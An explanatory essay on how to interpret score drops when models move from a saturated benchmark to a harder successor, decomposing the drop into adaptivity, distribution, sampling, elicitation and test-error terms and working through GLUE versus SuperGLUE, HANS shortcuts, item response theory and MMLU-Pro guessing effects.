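# What a score drop on a harder successor benchmark says about generalization

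## Successor benchmarks and the possible causes of a score drop

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, researchers tend to build a harder one, and the same models usually score lower on it. The score drop is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores on the old and new benchmarks.

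BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 80.2 on GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks. It scored only 69.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced to replace GLUE. The drop could have several causes, which differ in whether and why they would count against BERT. BERT might have learned patterns that help only on GLUE. SuperGLUE's questions might be harder, or might test something other than what GLUE measured. Researchers had had months to tune BERT-like systems to GLUE and no time to tune them to SuperGLUE. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

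### When a benchmark is saturated

People in the field loosely call a benchmark saturated when it is no longer useful for comparing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart, with the leading scores both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the leading scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, the top models might all score about 40% until a new training method improves some of them. The definition doesn't require human-level scores, because two models that both outscore people can still differ measurably from each other.

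To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard by the standard error of that gap, giving a ratio R. Their index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, their threshold for high saturation.

That count is less reliable than it looks. The index measures only the first condition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a stagnated benchmark can also get a high value. It also depends on how noise is estimated. To stop huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, the leader scores 90% and the fifth model 88%. Their formula gives a high index of about 0.82, but with all 10,000 items counted, the index would be practically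 zero. In their sensitivity check across the whole set, switching between the two conventions barely changes the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), yet only 18% of them keep the same grade. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

### Four kinds of successor

A successor benchmark replaces or extends a saturated one. Successors relate to the old test in very different ways, and what a score drop can mean depends largely on that relation.

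A replication consists of new items that researchers collect by the old test's procedure and intend to be equally hard. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) replicated two image-recognition tests and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. Either the old scores overstated the models' ability, or slight errors in replicating the procedure made the new images harder. Recht and colleagues favour the second explanation.

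Other successors alter the old items. Lo and Lo's MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. A typical change is a new requirement that filenames be in lowercase. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun of both versions with the same harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and records its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Because the changes are so small, familiarity with the original tasks is a plausible cause of the drops. But an added requirement also gives a model another way to fail, so a model that had never seen either version might lose points as well. A model trained before DeepSWE existed would be a good control.

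A harder test of the same skill is a different matter, because there the drop is intended. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of code changes, graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions touch 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its tasks carry more conditions that a solution must meet to score at all. All eight models that Cognition lists did worse on it. How much worse they did on average mostly reflects how hard Cognition chose to make the test. The differences between models are more interesting. Claude Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 stood 4.6 points apart on version 1.1 (54.6% and 50.0%) and 21.6 points apart on version 2.0 (45.5% and 23.9%). SWE-2 may have been working nearer the limit of its ability on the old tasks, or its training may have suited the old version unusually well. The scores are compatible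 with both. (Version 1.1 was also far from any ceiling, so makers do not always wait for saturation before they build a successor.)

Finally, a new test can have a similar name to the old one but measure an at least partly different skill. SuperGLUE is partly an example. Wang and colleagues kept two GLUE tasks, filtered out candidate tasks on which a BERT-based system already did too well, and added question answering and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). BERT's two scores are therefore averages over mostly different tasks. The lower SuperGLUE score doesn't by itself show that BERT was worse at the GLUE tasks than it seemed, just as a student's 69 in geography doesn't show that their 80 in history was too high.

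### Generalization and general capability

People often read a score drop as a failure to generalize, which can mean at least two things. In the narrow sense, generalization is performing well on new items from the same source as the old ones, and in the broad sense it is performing well on items from different sources and on different tasks. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a similar scale, starting with local generalization, where a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs correctly classifies new ones. Broad generalization covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the system's developers did not foresee, and extreme generalization covers tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. If the developer knew the tasks in advance and prepared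 the system for them, success on unseen items is weaker evidence of flexibility.

General capability is an ability common to many tasks, which researchers infer from scores on many benchmarks. The evidence for it is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well. The remaining variance has some structure too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis by Burnham whose second component is a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models, strong in coding and weak in vision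 and mathematics. A common factor does not show that one mechanism produces all the scores, because developers who improve every skill at once, with more data and computing power, would produce the same correlations.

A drop can count against narrow generalization, broad generalization or general capability without counting against the others. If a model has memorised the old test's answers and then does badly on a replication, the old score is no longer evidence of even narrow generalization, but the estimate of the model's general capability hardly changes if its results on twenty other benchmarks are clean. If the successor simply has harder items, the model might still earn its old score on fresh items from the old source, in which case its narrow generalization is intact. A coding model that handles any new task in the style of its training set, but does badly when the style changes,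 has strong narrow generalization and weak broad generalization. If every model loses about the same number of points, a ranking by general capability stays the same because it depends on differences between models.

### Splitting the drop into terms

Recht and colleagues give a formula that keeps these possibilities apart. They state it for error rates; for accuracy it reads as follows. Let S be the old test and S′ the new one. Let D be the source of the old items, imagined as an endless supply, and D′ the source of the new ones. A(S) is the model's accuracy on the old test, A(D) its average accuracy over the whole supply, and so on. Then:

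drop = A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

or, in words,

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The equation always holds, since it only adds and subtracts the same two quantities. The brackets are useful because they have different causes.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test overstates how well the model would do on new items of the same kind. It grows when researchers choose models or settings based on their results on that test, an effect called adaptive overfitting. The extreme case is contamination, where the test items themselves are in the training data. The gap also includes any effect of chance in which items were chosen for the old test.

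The distribution gap is the difference between the two sources for the model, and difficulty is its obvious component. The gap can come from a change in the questions or in the standard for a correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), which classifies shifts between training and test data, calls the first covariate shift and the second label shift. FrontierCode 2.0 combines the two, with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

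Benchmark-targeted training also contributes to the distribution gap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* separates training on a benchmark's own test items from training on material made to resemble them. Training on similar material raises accuracy across all of D, including on items that nobody has written yet. The adaptivity gap can then be zero even though the model's gains are specific to D, and accuracy drops only when the items come from D′. A large distribution gap therefore does not rule out benchmark-targeted training.

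Sampling error comes from chance in which items end up in the new test. Recht and colleagues used 10,000 images for their new ImageNet test, which keeps the 95% margin of error within about one point. Small tests have much wider margins. SuperGLUE's pronoun task has 146 test items, so BERT's score of 64.3% has a margin of about plus or minus eight points, although the task makes up only an eighth of the overall average.

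Language models and coding agents call for two more terms. They are an extension, and Recht and colleagues' formula does not contain them:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error + elicitation difference + test-error difference

Elicitation means the prompting, tools, memory and computing budget used to draw out a model's ability. The original formula assumes that the same fixed classifier is tested on both benchmarks. An agent's score depends on both the model and its set-up, which often changes from one test to the next. The elicitation difference is the number of points the model loses to a poor set-up on the new test, minus the number it loses on the old one. If the set-up is equally poor on both, the term is zero. In related work, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software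 issues, with the judgement of software maintainers. It found that a naive reading of the scores can overestimate how useful agents are without more elicitation or human feedback, but it did not treat the gap as a fundamental limit of capability.

The test-error difference is defined the same way, using points lost to faulty items or faulty grading. Recht and colleagues' formula would include systematic errors in the distribution gap. They should have a separate term because failing a broken item doesn't show inability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the faults cause correct solutions to be rejected and others let incomplete ones pass,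 so the test-error difference can be positive or negative.

Errors can also cancel out when scores on two benchmarks are compared. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for making the grading tests stricter without changing the tasks. The stricter tests lowered average success rates by 14.56 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16.46 points on a subset of SWE-Bench Pro. Lenient grading had inflated both sets of scores by similar amounts, so it can explain little of the 33-point gap between the best results on the two benchmarks.

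### Why two scores are not enough

BERT's drop of 11.2 points is a single number, so it can't determine the five unknowns in the extended formula. A simple model from Recht and colleagues' paper illustrates this. In it, each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of a test's items follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Expected accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ set to 1, a system with 80.2% accuracy has a skill 1.2 units above the difficulty of the average item. If the average item becomes half a unit harder and the skill stays the same, accuracy falls to 69.0%. This reproduces BERT's drop with no overfitting, although it is an illustration and not a fit, because GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are averages of several metrics. An adaptivity gap of 11.2 points with no change in difficulty would produce the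 same drop, as would a gap of 15 points on a slightly easier successor. Two large terms of opposite sign could also cancel and produce no drop.

Recht and colleagues say it is unclear how to disentangle the adaptivity and distribution gaps for a single model, so they tested many models from a decade of research. If repeated tuning on the old test had inflated the scores, later models, which had undergone more of that tuning, should have gained less on the new test than on the old. The two added terms, grading and elicitation, can be separated by changing one at a time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, distinguishes re-scoring, which applies a different grading rule to stored answers, from re-generation, which has the model answer the same questions again under a different prompt or configuration. Re-scoring isolates the effect of grading,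 and re-generation with the grading held fixed isolates the effect of elicitation, apart from random variation between runs.

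## GLUE and SuperGLUE

Besides BERT's averages on GLUE and SuperGLUE, researchers reported scores for each task, tested other models on both suites and built separate tests to catch shortcuts. Together, these results explain much of BERT's drop.

### GLUE and the human score

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing datasets into one benchmark. A model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a remark about a film is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP), and how similar two sentences are (STS-B). It must also judge whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is (MNLI and RTE). The last two tasks are to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) and what a pronoun refers to (WNLI). The training sets range from 634 examples for WNLI to 393,000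 for MNLI. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, some of which are accuracies and others correlations.

The best system in the GLUE paper scored 70.0, and BERT later reached 80.2. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, paid crowdworkers to do the same tasks. The workers read short instructions, practised on 20 examples per task and then labelled up to 500 test items, with five people voting on each item. They scored 87.1. By early July 2019, less than fifteen months after GLUE's publication, the model XLNet had reached 88.4. RoBERTa, which used BERT's architecture with much more training, had scored 88.5 as of 25 July, according to *RoBERTa* (2019).

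These models had passed a modest human score. On QQP, which uses pairs of questions from Quora, the crowdworkers got 80.4% right and BERT got 89.3%, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels. On the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, which widened the gap between their averages from 6.6 points to 10.2.

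XLNet's lead over the human score on GLUE also depended on WNLI, a task with 146 test items. In late May 2019, no system on the leaderboard had beaten the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Researchers then found ways to generate extra training data for the task, and by July XLNet scored 90.4% on it. If XLNet had scored 65.1% on WNLI, its GLUE average would have been 85.6, below the human score.

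### Choosing SuperGLUE's tasks

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues publicly called for task proposals and received about 30. They rejected many because of licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Of the rest, they dropped those that were too easy for BERT and those that people couldn't do without extensive training. They excluded PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions, because BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. They also excluded GAP, a pronoun task, because BERT trailed people by only 3.9 points (91.0 against 94.9). Tasks thus needed a low BERT score to be included, which by itself makes a drop likely.

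Eight tasks remained. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their mean, as the benchmark does.

| Task | What it asks | Training examples | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Whether a text commits its author to a statement | 250 | 79.7 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the cause or effect of a third | 400 | 70.6 | 100.0 |
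| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are true | 5,100 | 47.0 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | 101,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,500 | 71.6 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
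| Average | | | 69.0 | 89.8 |

Always choosing the most frequent answer gives an average of 47.1. A second system, BERT++, scored 71.5. For four of the tasks, it was first trained on a larger related dataset.

### Which model dropped?

XLNet and RoBERTa outscored people on GLUE. BERT scored nearly 20 points below people on SuperGLUE, but it had already trailed them by 6.9 points on GLUE. These results therefore don't show that the models that passed people on GLUE then fell behind them on SuperGLUE.

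RoBERTa is the better case because it has scores on both suites. Its SuperGLUE score, listed in *DeBERTa* (2020), was 84.6. That is 3.9 points below its GLUE score, a drop about a third the size of BERT's 11.2. RoBERTa went from 1.4 points ahead of people on GLUE to 5.2 behind on SuperGLUE. Its developers had some prior exposure to SuperGLUE, which had been out for about two months when RoBERTa appeared. They had already used its version of the pronoun data to improve their GLUE score.

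*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) offers a more systematic comparison. It reports GLUE and SuperGLUE test scores for five sizes of Google's T5 model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all trained in nearly the same way.

| Model | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Drop | RTE within GLUE | RTE within SuperGLUE |
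|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.2 | 69.0 | 11.2 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa | 88.5 | 84.6 | 3.9 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| T5-Small | 77.4 | 63.3 | 14.1 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| T5-Base | 82.7 | 76.2 | 6.5 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| T5-Large | 86.4 | 82.3 | 4.1 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| T5-3B | 88.5 | 86.4 | 2.1 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| T5-11B | 90.3 | 88.9 | 1.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| People | 87.1 | 89.8 | −2.7 | 93.6 | 93.6 |

The drop from GLUE to SuperGLUE shrinks steadily as the model grows, from 14.1 points to 1.4, although the tests stay the same. SuperGLUE is therefore not harder than GLUE by a fixed number of points, because the difference depends on the model.

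The T5 scores also help test one suspected cause of the drop, the months researchers had spent tuning BERT-like systems to GLUE. T5's developers worked with both suites from the start, so they had no such head start on GLUE. Linear interpolation between T5-Small and T5-Base gives a SuperGLUE score of about 70 for a T5 model with BERT's GLUE score, very close to BERT's actual 69.0. The comparison is rough because the two model families differ in many ways, but it suggests that GLUE-specific tuning explains little of the drop. At the upper end, T5-3B matches RoBERTa on GLUE and scores 1.8 points higher on SuperGLUE.

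Harder questions alone don't explain the pattern well either, at least in the simple model from the previous section, where every system faces the same increase in difficulty. An increase large enough to produce T5-Small's drop would have taken T5-11B from 90.3 to about 81, but T5-11B lost only 1.4 points. The averages also combine tasks that behave very differently. On COPA, T5-Small scored 46.0%, slightly below chance, and T5-11B scored 94.8%. Some of the new tasks were almost impossible for a small model and almost solved by a large one, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which model is tested.

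### Where BERT lost its points

RTE is in both suites, with the same data and format, so its items can serve as anchors. BERT's RTE score rose from 70.1% in Nangia and Bowman's GLUE results to 71.6% in SuperGLUE. (Their GLUE average for BERT is 80.5, slightly above the 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper.) The 1.5-point gain is probably noise from separate training runs, since T5-Small's two RTE scores differ by 3.4 points.

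The other shared task is the pronoun task, called WNLI in GLUE and WSC in SuperGLUE. BERT scored 65.1% on the first and 64.3% on the second, a difference of one item out of 146. Across the two shared tasks, BERT averaged 67.6 in GLUE and 68.0 in SuperGLUE. It averaged 84.2 on the seven tasks that SuperGLUE left out and 69.3 on the six that replaced them, so the whole drop comes from the change in tasks.

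GLUE and SuperGLUE use the same RTE items, so any overfitting to them would raise both scores equally. The comparison shows that BERT was fine-tuned about as effectively for SuperGLUE as for GLUE, but not whether it would have kept its 70% on new RTE items.

Small training sets are a likely reason BERT did badly on the new tasks. Before testing BERT on a task, researchers fine-tune it by training a separate copy further on that task's examples. Four of GLUE's nine tasks have more than 60,000 training examples, but only one of SuperGLUE's eight has more than 10,000, and three have fewer than 600.

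Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 5,000 training examples per GLUE task, and its average score fell from 80.5 to 75.8. With 1,000 examples it fell to 70.7, close to its SuperGLUE score. The test items stayed the same, so neither harder questions nor a new kind of question caused these drops. The typical SuperGLUE task has a few thousand training examples. If training set size mattered as much there as on GLUE, it would explain roughly five points of BERT's eleven-point drop from GLUE to SuperGLUE, and possibly more because three of the SuperGLUE tasks have very small training sets.

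BERT scored 86.7% on MNLI, which tests entailment as RTE does but has about 150 times as many training examples. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI before RTE, its RTE score rose from 71.6% to 79.0%. Evidently, RTE's 2,500 training examples were too few to show how well BERT could do on the task.

The scoring rules also affected the drop. MultiRC's score averages a lenient measure, which gives credit for each correct judgement about an answer, and a strict one, which gives credit only if every judgement about a question is correct. BERT scored 70.0 on the first and 24.0 on the second. Using the lenient measure alone would raise its SuperGLUE average to 71.8 and reduce the drop by 2.9 points. But GLUE also has a severe measure, the correlation used to score CoLA, on which BERT got only 60.5, so some of this effect cancels out. Averages of such different measures are too imprecise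 to interpret a difference of two or three points.

The pronoun task also seems to have contributed to the score drop, since BERT did worse on it than a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Much of this failure was due to how researchers posed the question. In SuperGLUE's BERT baseline, the model received one noun and the pronoun and decided whether they referred to the same thing. RoBERTa's developers instead blanked out the pronoun and had the model compare several candidate nouns, using the word prediction it had learned in its original training. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested both formats, and four in between, on the same models in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020). Switching from the first format to the second raised validation accuracy by 10.5 points for BERT and 21.1 for RoBERTa. With the five best runs of each format combined,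 RoBERTa gained only 6 points on the small test set (80% to 86%).

A gain of 10.5 points would add about 1.3 to BERT's SuperGLUE average. But BERT performed at the same level on GLUE's version of the task, where an equal gain would add 1.2. The poor format helps explain why BERT's SuperGLUE score was low, but hardly why it was lower than its GLUE score. BERT lost points to poor elicitation on both tests, so the elicitation difference in the extended formula is close to zero.

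### SuperGLUE's own saturation

Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps between BERT and people to be hard to close, especially on the pronoun task and COPA, where people had perfect scores. They also expected RTE to be difficult, and thought significant progress would require substantive innovations in areas such as learning from few examples.

Models quickly closed the gap with humans in average score. SuperGLUE came out in May 2019 with BERT++ at 71.5. By late October, T5-11B had reached 88.9, which closed 95% of the gap to the human score of 89.8. On 29 December 2020, a single DeBERTa model from Microsoft reached 89.9, and by 6 January 2021 a combination of DeBERTa models led the leaderboard with 90.3, ahead of a T5 system with additional techniques at 90.2. SuperGLUE lasted about nineteen months before a single model passed the human score, only a few months longer than GLUE.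 *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) already suggested that harder tests might have to replace it.

Results on individual tasks were also bad for the forecast, with one exception:

| Task | BERT, 2019 | T5-11B, October 2019 | DeBERTa, January 2021 | Best of the top five models, 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 71.6 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| COPA | 70.6 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
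| WSC | 64.3 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Only WiC stayed clearly below the human score, and it has unusually debatable answers.

The forecast about innovation is harder to judge. RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture and its training task of predicting hidden words, but it trained longer on about ten times as much text, with other adjustments, and scored 15.6 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE. The new format for the pronoun task accounts for about 3 of those points. T5's developers called the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important ingredient of their best results. With model size and the amount of training text held fixed, their smaller improvements in method added less than 2 points on SuperGLUE's validation data. Going from T5-Base to T5-11B added 12.7 points on the test data. Most of the improvement came from more data, computing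 power and parameters, which is evidence against reading BERT's 69.0 as a limit of its general approach.

The pronoun task was meant to test common sense. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concluded that the systems with high scores could resolve pronouns in short passages but had not demonstrated common sense or the ability to perform other language tasks.

### Doubts about the human baseline

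DeBERTa's lead over people on SuperGLUE was half a point, and all of it came from MultiRC, where DeBERTa scored 76.0 and people scored 66.9. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa averaged 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) rescaled every score so that the human level was 1 and included SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, which the official average leaves out. With these changes, DeBERTa scored 0.987, just below people.

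The human score on MultiRC is a weak standard for judging whether a model has surpassed people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced how researchers had obtained each of SuperGLUE's human scores. MultiRC's came from four annotators whose pay is unknown. Some of its official answers contradict each other: for one question, "Mass of the object" counts as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful person will lose points on such items, while a model may do better if it has learned patterns in how the data was labelled.

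Other comparisons were uneven in different ways. On seven of the ten datasets, counting the diagnostic sets, people answered only a sample of the test items, as few as 3% for BoolQ. ReCoRD workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The human score on WiC is an average over individuals, while most other tasks use a majority vote, which usually gives a higher score. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference, and on three of the six the majority disagreed with the official answer. Six items are too few to estimate the dataset's error rate, but they illustrate why a human score of 80% may reflect unclear answers more than human ability.

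Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that models understand language better than people, or that people understand it better than models. The same doubt applies to the early gaps, although BERT's 20.8-point deficit on SuperGLUE is far too large to come from a few bad labels. A lead or deficit of one or two points means very little.

People scored slightly higher on SuperGLUE than on GLUE (89.8 against 87.1), while every model in the comparison scored lower. This is partly because the new tasks were chosen to be manageable for people and hard for BERT. The size of the training sets also contributed, since people who already know English need few examples to learn a new task. The contrast alone therefore doesn't show that SuperGLUE needed a human kind of understanding that the models lacked.

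### Tests designed to catch shortcuts

GLUE models may still have relied on shortcuts, but the SuperGLUE drop is poor evidence that they did. Better evidence came from two tests that researchers had built to detect shortcuts.

GLUE included a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which experts wrote to cover particular features of language such as double negation and quantifiers ("all", "some", "no"). The task is entailment, and submitters had to run their MNLI system on it without retraining. Wang and colleagues checked in the GLUE paper that a classifier couldn't succeed by reading only the second sentence, a trick that works on some entailment datasets. The score is a correlation, with 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers. By mid-2019 models had reached 0.42, against 0.80 for six language researchers who labelled a sample of 100 examples.

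That gap is large, but the set consists of hand-picked difficult cases, and its makers warned that scores on it do not reflect general performance. The more informative results are the below-chance scores on some sentences with "or" and on sentences where a general statement entails a more specific one ("no dogs barked" entails "no small dogs barked"). A system that simply lacks a skill should guess and score near chance, so one that does reliably worse must be using a rule that gives the wrong answer.

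McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for such rules in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI judged a second sentence to be entailed whenever all its words appeared in the first. This rule works when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but it fails when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge". They also tested two narrower versions, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it. Both fail on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail that the artist slept.

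The HANS test has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, all using simple vocabulary. The word-matching rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. If the sentences are difficult for a model, it should make mistakes in both halves, whereas a model that follows the rule should be nearly perfect on the first half and nearly always wrong on the second.

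The smaller version of BERT had scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS it was almost perfect on most templates where the rule works, but it averaged about 12% on the 15 where the rule fails, when chance is 50%. It got 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% against an earlier estimate of 92% for MNLI, but they did about equally well where the answer was entailment (75%) and where it was not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Difficulty therefore can't explain why BERT's errors were concentrated where the rule fails.

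McCoy and colleagues then looked for the cause. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that support the word-matching rule and only 261 that contradict it. They added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS, about 8% of MNLI's size, and retrained BERT, which then did very well on HANS. So BERT's architecture could handle these sentences, but the original training data did little to discourage word matching. But when they left some templates out of the extra training, BERT handled some of those templates perfectly and got almost no examples of others right. In one case it seems to have replaced the old rule with a new one, that a passive first sentence never entails the second.

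The same counts show that the shortcut had little effect on BERT's GLUE score. Examples where the second sentence uses only words from the first make up about 0.6% of MNLI's training set, and examples that also go against the shortcut make up less than 0.1%. If the MNLI test set is similar, a model can fail on nearly all of those examples with almost no effect on its score. Retraining with the HANS-style examples left BERT's MNLI score almost unchanged at 84.4%. BERT's narrow generalization to new MNLI items could be as good as its score suggested even though its broad generalization to differently constructed sentences was very poor. A looser form of the shortcut, based on high but incomplete word overlap, might have affected the GLUE score more, but HANS does not measure it.

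BERT's 11.2-point drop showed that it was much weaker on a set of tasks chosen partly because it did poorly on them, most of which offered little training data. The drop didn't show which rules BERT was using, because SuperGLUE's makers did not design its items so that a shortcut and real understanding would lead to different answers. For the same reason, the later models' high averages can't show that they had stopped using shortcuts. The diagnostic set is better evidence of that. SuperGLUE kept it in a simplified form with two possible answers, on which BERT++ scored 38.0 and people 77.0 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). By 2023 Google's PaLM had reached 72.9, so later models had closed most of that gap as well.

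## Selecting harder items

SuperGLUE selected whole tasks partly because BERT did badly on them. Builders of other successor benchmarks select individual questions in a similar way, running one or more models on the candidates and keeping those the models get wrong. This almost guarantees that those models score lower. Part of the drop comes from harder questions, but part can be an artefact of choosing questions by particular models' mistakes.

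### Difficulty

Item response theory, which educational testers use for exams, places the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits this formula to language models, so θ can describe a model as well as a person.

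Suppose that a is 1 throughout, that every item on the old test has difficulty 0, and that every item on the successor has difficulty 3. Four models would then score as follows:

| Ability θ | Old test (b = 0) | Successor (b = 3) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 61 |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

The model with ability 1 loses 16 points more than the model with ability 3, even though no model's ability has changed. The drop is largest for a model whose ability lies midway between the difficulties of the two tests. Very weak models have few points to lose, and very strong ones can still do most of the harder items. A larger drop is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model had overfitted the old test.

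Log-odds allow a fairer comparison. The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal a(θ − b), so in this example every model loses exactly 3 units. If a successor is simply harder, the models' log-odds should fall by similar amounts, and a model that loses far more than the others should be investigated. This is only an approximation, because real items differ in discrimination as well as difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the assumption of equal discrimination on eight benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, the discrimination estimates varied by roughly a factor of ten.

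The formula also explains why builders want hard items. Models with abilities 3 and 4 would score 95% and 98% on the old test but 50% and 73% on the successor, where the wider gap makes them much easier to tell apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026) make the same point in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, using a model in which an item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. As the systems improve, the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones, so a builder who wants to tell strong models apart has to use a test on which they score lower.

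### Guessing on MMLU and MMLU-Pro

The two-parameter formula gives a weak model almost no chance on a hard item, but on a multiple-choice test the model can guess. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a version with a third parameter, c, for the chance of answering correctly when the item is far too difficult:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

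With m options and blind guessing, the chance c of a correct guess is 1/m. In the simplest case, a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, so it scores k + (1 − k)/m. A model that knows 80% of the answers scores 85% with four options and 82% with ten, a drop of three points caused only by fewer lucky guesses.

This matters for MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, and for its successor MMLU-Pro, most of whose questions have ten options. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that models score 16 to 33 points lower on the successor. It gives paired scores for five models that reasoned step by step before answering. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those scores.

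| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Drop | Part due to guessing | Predicted MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 72.6 | 16.1 | 2.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5 | 63.7 | 22.8 | 2.7 | 66.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4 | 55.7 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 7.5 | 34.1 |

Guessing accounts for 2 to 8 points of each drop. Weaker models lose more points this way because they guess more often. The effect of the extra options is probably larger than this, since a model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and adding six plausible options would lower that chance.

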